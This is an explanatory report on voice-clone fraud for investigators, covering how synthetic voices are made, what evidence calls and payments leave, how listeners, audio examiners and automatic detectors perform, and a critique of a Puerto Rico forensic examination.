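# Synthetic voices in fraud investigations: detection, attribution and forensic evidence

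## How a cloned-voice fraud works and what it leaves for police

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person. The technology has ordinary uses, and King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the term "voice cloning" probably began with researchers who built synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Criminals use the same technology to pose as relatives, executives or officials and ask for money. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a case from Kolkata in which a 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and needed money urgently. The man transferred Rs 95,990 in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy and learned that he had not made the call.

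Nobody has a good count of such frauds. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints from the American public that mention AI, with losses of about $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, though AI may only have been used to write chat messages in them. Victims attributed just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a clone of a loved one's voice to ask for help. The FBI believes that many victims do not realise AI played a part, which would make these figures too low. The figures could also be too high, because a victim who reports a clone may have heard a good human mimic.

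### From a voice sample to a synthetic voice

The criminal first needs a sample of the target's speech. *ClearMask* (2025), a proposal for protecting speech against cloning, describes samples taken from public videos on sites such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and from live speech in online meetings and phone calls. The survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) puts the amount needed at under 30 seconds, though far less is often enough. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 cloning programs and found that the likeness improved steeply as the sample grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off for most programs. Background noise in the sample made little difference to word accuracy in about half the programs, but a second person talking over the target made all the programs perform worse.

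This step leaves little for police. The clip may still be on the criminal's computer, and the video site may have a log of who accessed the video, but thousands of people may have watched it. A sample taken from an earlier phone call is more useful to police, because the target may remember an odd call and the telephone company may still have a record of it.

The sample then goes into a generator, the program that produces the synthetic voice. In text-to-speech the criminal types the words. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, break the usual process into three parts:

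1. A speaker encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers that characterises the target's voice.
2. An acoustic model combines those numbers with the text and predicts an acoustic description of the speech. Commonly this is a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band from moment to moment.
3. A vocoder turns the description into a sound wave.

Many recent generators replace the chart and the vocoder with a neural codec. A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission, and a neural codec does this with a learned network. The generator predicts the codec's compressed symbols one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound.

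Earlier neural cloning methods retrained the model on each target, producing a separate model file for each voice that police could find on a seized computer. The most common method in current research, zero-shot cloning, leaves the model unchanged and uses the sample only to steer the output. The computer may then hold nothing specific to the victim except the sample and the finished audio. The newest generators also vary their output at random, as King points out, so police who enter the same text and sample into the same program should not expect an identical recording. King adds that all synthetic sound waves contain tell-tale flaws, audible or not. Detectors, the programs that score a recording as real or synthetic, depend on such flaws.

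In voice conversion, unlike text-to-speech, a person still speaks. An encoder extracts the spoken content from the criminal's speech, and a decoder rebuilds it in the target's voice. Most systems treat rhythm and melody crudely, copying the length of each speech sound from the speaker and shifting the pitch into the target's range. They never separate voice from content perfectly, so traces of the original speaker remain and could help police identify the criminal. Text-to-speech can't be traced this way, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expose Your Disguise*, because there is no original speaker.

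A victim's report that the caller answered questions fluently does not establish whether the caller used text-to-speech or voice conversion. Zhang and colleagues consider text-to-speech too slow for live fraud, whereas voice conversion can run with a delay of under a tenth of a second. On that view, a fluent caller must be a person speaking through a converter. But Sun and colleagues describe text-to-speech systems from 2025 designed for low delay, and a fraudster can also prepare likely answers in advance.

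The evidence left after this step depends mostly on where the generator ran. All 18 programs in the tests by Jin and colleagues were open-source, and a criminal who runs one at home leaves traces on that computer and perhaps nowhere else. If the criminal uses a commercial cloning service, the company may hold account details, a payment record, the uploaded voice sample and the text.

### The call, the recording and the payment

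The criminal makes an internet call and either plays the cloned voice or speaks through the converter. The calling provider passes the call to a telephone carrier, which may pass it to another, until it reaches the victim's telephone company. Each company usually logs the time, the numbers and the company that handed it the call. The calling provider may also have the customer's sign-up details and the internet addresses the customer connected from. These logs matter because a caller can falsify the number on the victim's screen.

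None of these logs contains the conversation. Telephone companies do not routinely record calls, and many live calls leave no recording. After a call like the one in Kolkata, police may have only a bank transfer, an entry in a call log and the frightened victim's memory of the call. Neither a detector nor an audio examiner can then test whether the voice was synthetic, because there is no audio to analyse.

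Audio survives in a few common situations. A voicemail stays on the telephone company's system or on the handset. A voice message in a chat application is a file on the recipient's phone. Banks and other businesses record many calls to their call centres, so a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to pose as a customer may be recorded.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April, to build rapport before gaining access to personal accounts. By December the bureau had evidence of similar impersonations as far back as 2023, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The senders moved their targets to an encrypted messaging application, where some asked for personal documents or a wire transfer.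 A target who saved the opening voice message can give police a recording to examine. Police will usually need the sender's or target's phone to recover what followed on the encrypted application, because the operator of such a service generally cannot read the content.

Even a surviving recording differs from the audio the generator produced. Jin and colleagues put cloned speech through seven kinds of compression and transmission. All seven distorted it, and a simulated telephone line altered its spectrum most. Police therefore do better with the original voicemail or message file than with a copy the victim made by holding a second phone to the loudspeaker, which distorts the speech further.

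The payment leaves the most dependable record. Victims of online fraud pay by bank transfer, card, cryptocurrency, payment app, gift card, cheque or cash, and in most of these cases a company has a record of the time, amount and destination. The first destination is often a mule account, a bank account in someone else's name that the money passes through. The FBI also uses the payment details in complaints to try to stop or recover transfers, so speed matters. The payment record exists even if nobody recorded the call, but it doesn't show whether the voice was cloned or imitated by a person.

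### Three separate questions

Police who do have a recording need to work out whether the voice was synthetic, which generator made it, and who used that generator. An answer to one question can easily be mistaken for an answer to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

Suppose the Kolkata caller had left his plea as a voicemail. Ajoy's denial, if true, shows that somebody impersonated him, but a mimic could have done that without software. Even if an examiner concludes, on good grounds, that the voice is synthetic, dozens of programs could have produced it. Further analysis might link the recording to XTTS, one of the open-source programs in the tests by Jin and colleagues. But anyone can download XTTS, so police would have no customer list to search.

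A commercial generator would help police only somewhat. Even if the cloning company finds the account that produced the message, police still have to establish who was using it, because the account holder may have registered with a stolen card or shared the password.

Voice conversion complicates the third question further, because the person who spoke may not have planned the fraud. The FBI describes criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use the forced labour of trafficking victims to run a related kind of fraud, cryptocurrency investment scams. Correctly identifying the speaker in such an operation could lead police to another victim.

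Police may also have strong evidence of who carried out a fraud when they cannot test whether the voice was synthetic. If no one recorded the call, a suspect's laptop might still contain a clip of Ajoy's voice, a script about a hospital and the login for the calling account, which together would be strong evidence against the suspect. A synthetic voice does not prove a fraud, since some people who have lost their own voice to illness speak through a clone of it. A recording may also be only partly synthetic, because editing software can replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest alone.

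### How to read an error rate

A detector gives each recording a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a recording counts as synthetic. The false positive rate is the share of real recordings that the detector wrongly labels synthetic, and the false negative rate is the share of synthetic recordings that it wrongly labels real.

Take an invented detector that scores recordings from 0 to 1, and test it on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic recordings. The results at three thresholds might look like this:

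| Threshold | Real recordings called synthetic | False positive rate | Synthetic recordings called real | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 250 | 25% |

Every row shows the same detector at a different threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer genuine callers but misses more clones. A bank that can ring its customers back might accept the middle row, while an investigator about to accuse someone of fabricating a recording would want the bottom row or something stricter. No useful threshold eliminates false positives. King regards the mislabelling of some genuine speech as a basic difficulty of all detectors.

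At a threshold of 0.4 both rates are 8%, and researchers call this shared value the equal error rate. They use it to compare detectors with a single number, where 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. It is a poor guide to how a detector will perform at the threshold the police or a bank actually use. It also depends heavily on which program generated the synthetic recordings. When Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on speech from their 18 programs, the median equal error rate was 0.67% for OZSpeech and 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS. In a test of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic recordings, that would mean about 7 mistakes of each kind for OZSpeech and about 413 for Qwen3-TTS.

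People can also mistake a detector's false positive rate, the share of real recordings it flags, for the chance that a flagged recording is real. If a call centre used the invented detector at a threshold of 0.5 to screen 10,000 recordings, 10 of them clones, the detector would catch about 9 clones and flag about 500 genuine callers. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged recordings would be synthetic, even though the false positive rate is only 5%. Forensic scientists deal with this by reporting a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is if the recording is synthetic with how probable it is if the recording is real. They leave the court to weigh the other evidence.

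## What listeners and audio examiners can establish

The victim is usually the first witness to a cloned voice, and may tell police with certainty that "it was her voice". Recognising a person's voice is a different skill from noticing that a voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested the two separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States from only two recorded responses each.

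In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips came from one real speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

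### What a victim's recognition is worth

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a larger identity test, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its target to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker and 26% for recordings of two different speakers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group.

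The two experiments' results differ most for real voices, probably because of how the recordings were obtained. Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through one web application. Tang and Groh took their recordings from interviews and podcasts, where a person can sound quite different from one occasion to the next. When Tang and Groh used two segments of a single recording, "same" answers rose to 91%.

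In Tang and Groh's data, listeners said "same" about 2.7 times as often for the real person as for someone similar, but only about 1.2 times as often for the real person as for the clone. By these likelihood ratios, a victim's recognition of a voice is modest evidence that the speaker was not a stranger using their own voice, and hardly any evidence that the voice was not a clone.

In 78% of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected, the listener could not pick the speaker's name from a list of four. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than that, and familiarity seems to make people more sensitive to a clone's flaws. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's voice. They found the clones less trustworthy than the real recordings, or about equally so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones.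 But these ratings of character don't show whether someone would fall for the voice. A victim also hears it over the phone while frightened, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse when their attention is on something other than the voice.

Police learn more from the rest of the victim's account: how long the caller spoke, the exact words, any background sounds, and whether the caller answered unexpected questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 56.7% on scripted clips and 76.7% on unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Barrington and colleagues suggest using open-ended questions to draw a suspicious caller into a longer conversation.

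### When real voices sound fake

Listeners also mistake real speech for fake. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online listening game from 2021 with 1,768 players and speech from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Accuracy on synthetic clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, meaning that players labelled more than a third of them fake.

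A verdict of "fake" from one of these players has a likelihood ratio of about 2, since players gave that verdict to 71.2% of the synthetic clips and 35.9% of the real ones. Even that may overstate how well listeners would do in a fraud case, because players identified only 61.3% of clips from commercial services. But the game deliberately showed the easiest fakes less often, which lowered the average. The players were volunteers, and some may have taken part in both years. Still, listeners may now be more likely to believe a suspect who falsely claims that a genuine recording of him is a clone.

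Listeners' judgments also depend on which other voices they hear. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 real voices and their clones to 50 listeners, who called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Another 50 listeners heard the same real recordings mixed with less convincing, generic AI voices, and called 81% of the real recordings human. A detective who plays example clones to a witness before the disputed recording may therefore change the witness's answer.

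Only one of these experiments used fraud scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged whether 16 short openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams were spoken by a human or a synthetic voice. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The clips used only two generic synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the low score may be largely due to those particular voices. The study also did not test impersonation of someone the listener knows. Participants said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uhs" and "ums" into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Participants who got a clip wrong were often fairly confident.

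Practice helps only a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% once they had played more than fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their ability to tell those voices from real ones. Listening to many clones does not by itself make a detective an expert witness.

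### How an examiner tests a recording

If a recording survives, police can give it to an audio examiner. The traditional task is authentication, which means determining whether a recording is what someone says it is and whether anyone has edited it. The main American guidance is *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* (2018), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidelines for forensic laboratories. SWGDE tells examiners to begin by clarifying what is claimed about the recording: which device made it, when and where, who was present, and who has had the file since. Examiners should also guard against information from the submitter that could bias them.

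SWGDE's *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* recommends that examiners work from the original recording or an exact digital copy, and advises against ever re-recording a loudspeaker through a microphone. To check that a copy is exact, the examiner runs both files through a hash function, which turns all the data in a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, that will almost certainly change if the file does. A matching hash, together with a written chain of custody, shows that the laboratory examined the file that police collected, but not what happened to the file before someone first calculated its hash.

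File structure often gives the clearest evidence of editing. SWGDE's authentication guidance includes a sample case in which one party says a recorder ran continuously during a conversation and the other says somebody paused it. Data in the file identifies the recorder as an Olympus model and shows that the session lasted 36 seconds, with only 4 seconds recorded. The laboratory makes test recordings on the same model, then opens a copy of the submitted file in the editing program Adobe Audition, removes a piece and saves the rest. In the edited copy, Adobe's entries replace the Olympus ones. The submitted file still has the Olympus entries, and its waveform shows a restart after about 2.7 seconds. The laboratory concludes that the file is consistent with an original recording that contains a pause.

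A recording's compression history can expose an edit even when the edit leaves no name in the file. Most phones compress sound as they record it. Editing the recording generally means decompressing it and then compressing it again, which leaves statistical traces in the stored values. These traces alone don't prove that someone edited the file, because a messaging application can also recompress an unedited one.

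Some recordings also contain a faint hum from the electricity supply. The supply's frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country, but it drifts slightly from moment to moment, and the drift is the same across a whole grid. An examiner can compare the drift in the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to work out when the recording was made. A sudden jump in the hum may mark a cut. Many recordings contain no usable hum, including the one in SWGDE's sample case.

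The examiner also listens to the recording repeatedly and checks its spectrogram, a chart of sound energy by frequency over time, for signs of cuts. A join may appear as a click, a gap or a sudden change in background noise. SWGDE tells examiners to run every applicable test and never to rely on a single one. The result can be "consistent with an original", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent with an original", and the examiner should not claim absolute certainty.

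Speaker comparison is a separate specialism that examines the voice itself. Its basic measurements include pitch, the number of times a second the vocal folds open and close, and formants, the bands of frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. The first formant depends mainly on how open the mouth is, and the second mainly on how far forward the tongue is. Examiners may also look at where a speaker breathes and how the room echoes. All of these vary for the same person with mood, effort and the telephone line, so the examiner needs recordings known to be of that person and made in similar conditions.

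### What the guidance covers

American guidance still barely covers voice cloning. In August 2026, SWGDE's *current documents* page still offered the 2018 authentication guidance, which does not mention synthetic speech, and no title on the page referred to synthetic audio. NIST's Speaker Recognition Subcommittee, which develops American standards for identifying speakers, offers an introductory guide called "Is this a Deepfake?", but none of the standards it listed in May 2026 was specifically about synthetic speech.

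The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) publishes one manual on digital audio authenticity and another on forensic speaker comparison. The International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA) refers its members to both on its *Guidance* page, a collection of casework resources that lists no separate ENFSI manual on synthetic speech.

Both specialisms can miss a cloned voice. An authentication examiner asks whether someone altered the recording, and a speaker-comparison examiner traditionally asks whether two recordings come from the same person or from different people. If a program spoke in the daughter's voice, both of the comparison examiner's possible answers are misleading. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) therefore recommends weighing synthesis as a third explanation wherever it is plausible.

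### An authentic recording of a synthetic voice

A recording can pass every authentication test even if the voice on it is synthetic. Suppose a woman's phone records her calls automatically, and a fraudster calls and plays a clone of her son's voice asking for money. The file on her phone has the right metadata, one round of compression and no cuts, and its start time matches the telephone company's log. The result of every authentication test is "consistent with an original", which is correct because the phone did record that call and nobody altered the file.

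Better authentication tests would not solve this. An authentication examination, as SWGDE defines it, checks whether a recording is consistent with the way someone says it was made, and the woman's account of how she got the recording is true. Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same limit in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test*. They write that a tampering test can at best find no evidence of tampering, and that the whole recording could still be a deepfake.

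The reverse also happens, because a recording can fail authentication even though every word in it is real. Whether someone edited the recording and whether the voice is synthetic are independent questions:

| | Real voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Unedited recording** | An ordinary voicemail | A phone's recording of a call in which a fraudster played a clone |
| **Edited recording** | Genuine words that someone cut and rearranged | A real call into which someone pasted a synthetic sentence |

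Authentication can help to show whether a recording has been altered. It can't show whether the voice is human or synthetic, except where someone has pasted synthetic speech into a real recording and left a detectable join. An examiner who writes only that "the recording is authentic" may lead a court to think that the voice is authentic too. A safer report would say that the examiner found no sign that the audio was altered after it was recorded, and did not test whether a person or a program produced the voice.

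Authentication is still worth doing in a fraud case because it ties the voice to a particular call at a particular time. Investigators can then trace that call through the telephone companies' records.

### The Puerto Rico recording

A case from Puerto Rico shows how difficult it is to conclude from odd measurements that a voice is synthetic. In *When Voices Lie*, a Forensic Magazine article, Fernández and Flores Báez describe examining a 76-second file that a court sent them in February 2025, reportedly a recording of a phone call between three people. They focused on two places where a voice says the same woman's name, to test whether the alleged speaker had said it.

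They recorded her saying the name three times with a studio microphone in a sound-treated room. They then compared those reference recordings with the disputed ones:

| Measurement | Reference recordings | Disputed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 227–253 Hz | 336–384 Hz |
| Second formant in "e" and "i" | 2,100–2,460 Hz | 1,140 Hz in "e", 1,220 Hz in "i" |
| Third formant | Above 2,750 Hz | Below 2,300 Hz |

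They also found no breath before or after the name, a flat intonation, several clicks, a burst of static, and call-waiting tones that they attributed to another device. They called it an "undeniable conclusion" that the voice had not come from natural, continuous human speech. They believed someone had assembled the recording from pieces, probably including AI-generated speech.

The difference in pitch has ordinary explanations. The disputed range is centred on 360 Hz and the reference range on 240 Hz, so the disputed voice is about 50% higher. People easily raise their pitch that much when they call out to someone, and the examiners mention "calling out a name" when they discuss the missing breaths, but their subject was saying a name on request in a quiet studio. Another woman or a child could also have a naturally higher voice.

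A raised voice or a different speaker doesn't explain the formants so easily. The tongue is well forward in "e" and "i", which puts the second formant near 2,000 Hz or higher in most adults. A value of 1,140 Hz would be strange for almost anyone, so the measurement needs checking first.

Formant software can insert a false formant between the first and the true second, and so count the true second formant as the third. The disputed "third formant", below 2,300 Hz, could then be the real second formant, which lay between 2,100 and 2,460 Hz in the reference recordings. Overtones fall at multiples of the pitch, so in high voices they are far apart and the software is more likely to mistake a strong one for a formant. The disputed 1,140 Hz is three times 380 Hz, a pitch within the disputed range, though 1,220 Hz doesn't fit this pattern. This doesn't prove an error, but the article reports no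 software settings or manual check to rule one out.

The examiners were also comparing a studio recording with a telephone recording, and a telephone line alters the spectrum of speech, as the tests by Jin and colleagues showed. The Puerto Rico file had also been compressed in the M4A format, and the examiners' conversion to an uncompressed format could not restore what compression had removed. They then applied a filter that kept only frequencies between 300 and 3,500 Hz. The lower limit is above the pitch of the reference voice and below the pitch of the disputed voice, so the filter removes the lowest component of the reference voice but keeps that of the disputed voice. Software can often calculate pitch from the remaining overtones, so the filter may have done no harm. The article does not make clear whether the examiners measured pitch before or after filtering.

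Missing breaths are weak evidence that a voice is synthetic. A person can say a name without an audible breath on either side, and noise suppression on a phone can remove quiet sounds between words. Audible breaths are not dependable evidence of a real voice either, since Bhatti and colleagues used a commercial service whose settings could add breath sounds to synthetic speech. When Barrington and colleagues asked listeners how they had decided, the least accurate relied on breathing as often as on inflection, while the most accurate relied on inflection more than any other cue.

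The clicks and tones fit an edited recording better than they fit a synthetic voice. Someone could have pasted in a genuine recording of another person, or of the same woman on another day. The sounds could also have innocent causes, since a call-waiting tone in a three-person call might come from any of the phones, and a poor connection can produce clicks and static. The article does not describe any comparison of the file's structure with test recordings from the phone that supposedly made it, the kind of test that settled SWGDE's sample case.

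The large mismatch between the recording's formants and the woman's is also poor evidence of cloning in particular, because a program that imitated her well should have produced formants close to hers. The examiners explain the mismatch by saying that AI copies the timbre of a voice but fails to reproduce the resonances of the mouth and nose. Those resonances are a large part of timbre, however, and they appear as peaks in the mel spectrogram that many generators predict. A bad clone could explain the mismatch, but a different speaker, a different way of speaking or a faulty measurement would explain it at least as well.

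Ronin4n6 Labs' *When Claims Outpace Science*, a January 2026 blog post, criticizes the article's method. It accepts that smooth spectra or missing breaths may be useful leads, but argues that they do not amount to a forensic method because nobody had published a validation study with known error rates, repeatable results and tests across different generators. On this view, an examiner can report only inconsistencies between a recording and what would be expected of natural speech captured by a real device in a real place.

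The post's central objection stands. Fernández and Flores Báez give no figure for how often their procedure would call a real telephone voice synthetic, and without one nobody can say how much their findings should count. Their certainty also goes against the SWGDE guidance they cite for their documentation. The post is careless in places, however. For example, it credits the article with an argument from inconsistent metadata that the article does not make.

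The observations support a narrower statement, that the name as spoken in the file does not match three studio recordings of the alleged speaker and that the file has clicks and tones that need explaining. That is a good reason to ask for the phone that made the recording and for the call records of all three people. An examiner could also have the woman call out the name over the same kind of phone connection, record other women doing the same, and make several clones of her voice. A second examiner who did not know which recordings were which could then measure them all. The case for synthesis would mostly fail if the real calls gave values like those in the disputed file, and would become much stronger if only the clones did.

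The article does not report what the court decided.

### Sounds around the voice and a second recording

An examiner can also look for evidence in the sounds around a voice. Earshot, a non-profit organisation that investigates audio evidence in human rights cases, examines these sounds as well as the voice itself. A room adds echo to a speaker's voice, and background sounds normally continue while the person talks. If the echo changes from one sentence to the next, or the traffic outside stops whenever the caller speaks, the examiner has something specific to investigate. Background sound can also contradict the caller's story, for example if he says he is in a busy hospital corridor but the recording has almost no echo or background noise.

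Such a contradiction may show that the caller lied about where he was, which matters in a fraud case even if the voice is real. It is weaker evidence that the voice is synthetic. Phones suppress background noise, sometimes only while nobody is speaking, so the background of a genuine call can come and go. A fraudster can also mix in hospital noise, or play the clone through a loudspeaker in a real corridor to pick up a real echo. Listeners in experiments by Barrington and colleagues often mentioned background noise as a clue, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on how well they did.

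A second recording of the same event gives firmer evidence about editing, because the examiner no longer has to find traces of the edit itself. Lei and colleagues developed a method for short news clips that circulate online. It compares a clip with a trusted recording of the whole speech in three steps:

1. The program finds the part of the trusted recording that the clip seems to come from.
2. It lines up the two recordings twice, once on the assumption that the clip is intact, so that they run in step throughout, and once on the assumption that someone has inserted, removed or replaced some of the sound.
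3. Where the two alignments differ, it calculates which assumption makes the observed sounds more probable.

Researchers tested comparison with a trusted recording by making ten-second clips from recordings of 20 speakers, compressing them, and inserting, deleting or replacing passages as short as a quarter of a second. The inserted speech came from elsewhere in the same recording, so the speaker and room matched, and an examiner looking only for a change of voice or echo would have found nothing. The comparison does not depend on how smooth the edit is, but it cannot be done without a trusted recording.

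Private calls seldom have a trusted second recording, although a bank may have one of its own calls with a customer. In the Puerto Rico case, a recording from another phone on the call could have shown whether the disputed name was heard at that point. If the name was missing from that recording, someone had probably added it to the first file later. If both recordings contained the name, the first file was unlikely to have been edited later to add it, but someone could still have played a cloned voice during the call, because both phones would have recorded it.

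## How automatic detectors work and how they score in controlled tests

An automatic detector takes one recording and scores how closely the speech resembles the synthetic speech in its training data. It doesn't need a second recording of the call or a sample of the real person's voice. According to King, all current detectors share the same basic design, in which a feature extractor turns the recording into numbers and a classifier turns those numbers into a score.

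### From recording to verdict

Older detectors used features that engineers had designed by hand, such as measures of the energy in each frequency band. Most recent ones take their features from a large network already trained on ordinary speech. During this pretraining, the network typically predicts stretches of sound hidden from it, so nobody needs to label the recordings. One such network was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). Pretraining gives a network a detailed model of how speech sounds, but no specific information about fakes.

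Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, built a detector simple enough to follow from end to end:

1. The program cuts a long recording down to its middle four seconds, stored as 64,000 measurements of the sound wave.
2. WavLM Base, a network pretrained on 960 hours of English speech, describes the clip in steps of 20 milliseconds, with 768 numbers for each step.
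3. The program averages those numbers over time, which leaves a single list of 768 for the whole clip.
4. A small classifier combines the list into one score.
5. A threshold turns the score into a verdict of real or synthetic.

Only the classifier learned from labelled examples of real and synthetic speech. Many other detectors also adjust the pretrained network on such examples, a step called fine-tuning. *DeepFense* (2026) trained 152 combinations of network, classifier and training data, three times each, and found that the choice of pretrained network affected accuracy most and the choice of classifier hardly at all.

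Many open detectors share the four-second limit. If an examiner gave this detector the 76-second file from Puerto Rico, it would analyze only four seconds from the middle, so the examiner would have to cut the file into pieces to test the disputed name. Because of the averaging, a single synthetic word in a real sentence may barely change the score.

### Learning the wrong difference

Many detectors are trained on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset built for a competition on detecting synthetic speech. Its training set has 2,580 real recordings and 22,800 synthetic ones from six generating systems. Training adjusts a detector until its scores separate the two groups, but the process doesn't distinguish traces of synthesis from accidental differences in how the dataset was assembled. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues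 (2026) call a detector's reliance on such accidental differences a shortcut.

The best-known shortcut for detectors is the silence at the start and end of a recording, which is longer in ASVspoof 2019's real recordings than in its synthetic ones. Elabid and Arar trained classifiers on the original recordings, then trimmed these silences from the test recordings only. The equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on which of the network's 12 layers supplied the features, although the trimming was meant to leave the speech intact.

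Rubio and colleagues instead added four seconds of silence to the end of synthetic clips. For a detector with standard training, this raised a weighted error score, on which 0 is perfect, from 0.004 to about 0.18. Silence at the start worsened the score even more, but these detectors process only about four seconds of audio, so the added silence may simply have pushed the speech out of the part they analyze.

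They also trained a detector on recordings that they had randomly trimmed, compressed and mixed with noise. Adding silence to the test clips raised its error score only from 0.203 to about 0.28, so it depended much less on silence than the standard detector did. But it was far less accurate on the unaltered clips, and no better than the standard detector even on the clips with added silence. Adding a newer collection, ASVspoof 5, to the standard training reduced the reliance on silence but did not eliminate it, because the new recordings had a similar imbalance. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) also reports that more varied training data made detectors less dependent on such cues, though some dependence on silence persisted.

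Detectors also respond to cues other than silence. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) traced the verdicts of three detectors to particular moments in each recording. In one recording, one detector had responded to an "s", another to an "e", and the third to the end of a word and a silence. An examiner therefore can't assume that a verdict of "synthetic" rests on a flaw in the voice that a person could identify.

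A detector can also learn real traces of synthesis that are too narrow to be useful. King argues that training on known fakes ties a detector to the generators that made them. Some researchers instead train the detector to draw a tight boundary around real speech and treat everything outside it as suspect, which risks flagging unusual but genuine speech.

### The Podonos benchmark

Companies that sell detectors tend to advertise about 99% accuracy, each on its own test set. In May 2026, Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, published *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, a post introducing a common test to replace these claims.

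The test has 4,524 English clips with an average length of 4.8 seconds, half of them real. According to the project's public repository, Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, the real speech comes from VCTK (110 speakers with a range of accents), LJ Speech (one audiobook reader) and part of LibriTTS (904 speakers). The synthetic half comes from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos used a transcription program to check that each synthetic clip contained the intended words, then converted all the clips to a mix of six file formats. Anyone can download the audio, but only Podonos has the labels. Podonos scores every detector at the threshold its maker has set.

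The release of 29 October 2026 covers 28 systems. The fullest account of it is by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, who work for the company in first place. The figures for Pindrop, Hive, Reality Defender and nine downloadable detectors also appear in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, a post from June. A selection of the October results shows the spread:

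| System | Accuracy | Real speech called synthetic | Synthetic speech called real | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Vendor |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% | Podonos |
| pellav2 (downloadable) | 95.82% | 5.5% | 2.8% | Vendor |
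| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | Vendor |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | Podonos |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | Podonos |
| NII AntiDeepfake (downloadable) | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% | Podonos |
| Wav2Vec2, trained on ASVspoof 2019 (downloadable) | 62.89% | 13.4% | 60.8% | Podonos |
| AASIST3 (downloadable) | 47.63% | 6.3% | 98.4% | Podonos |

Neural Defend's detector made three mistakes in 4,524 clips, and a smaller version of it did equally well. Pindrop's made 224. Hive's missed about 690 of the 2,262 synthetic clips but flagged only about 54 real ones, so its "synthetic" verdicts were usually right and its "real" verdicts were much less reliable. Reality Defender's flagged more than half the real speech it scored. It rejected 779 clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds, so its accuracy was measured only on the rest.

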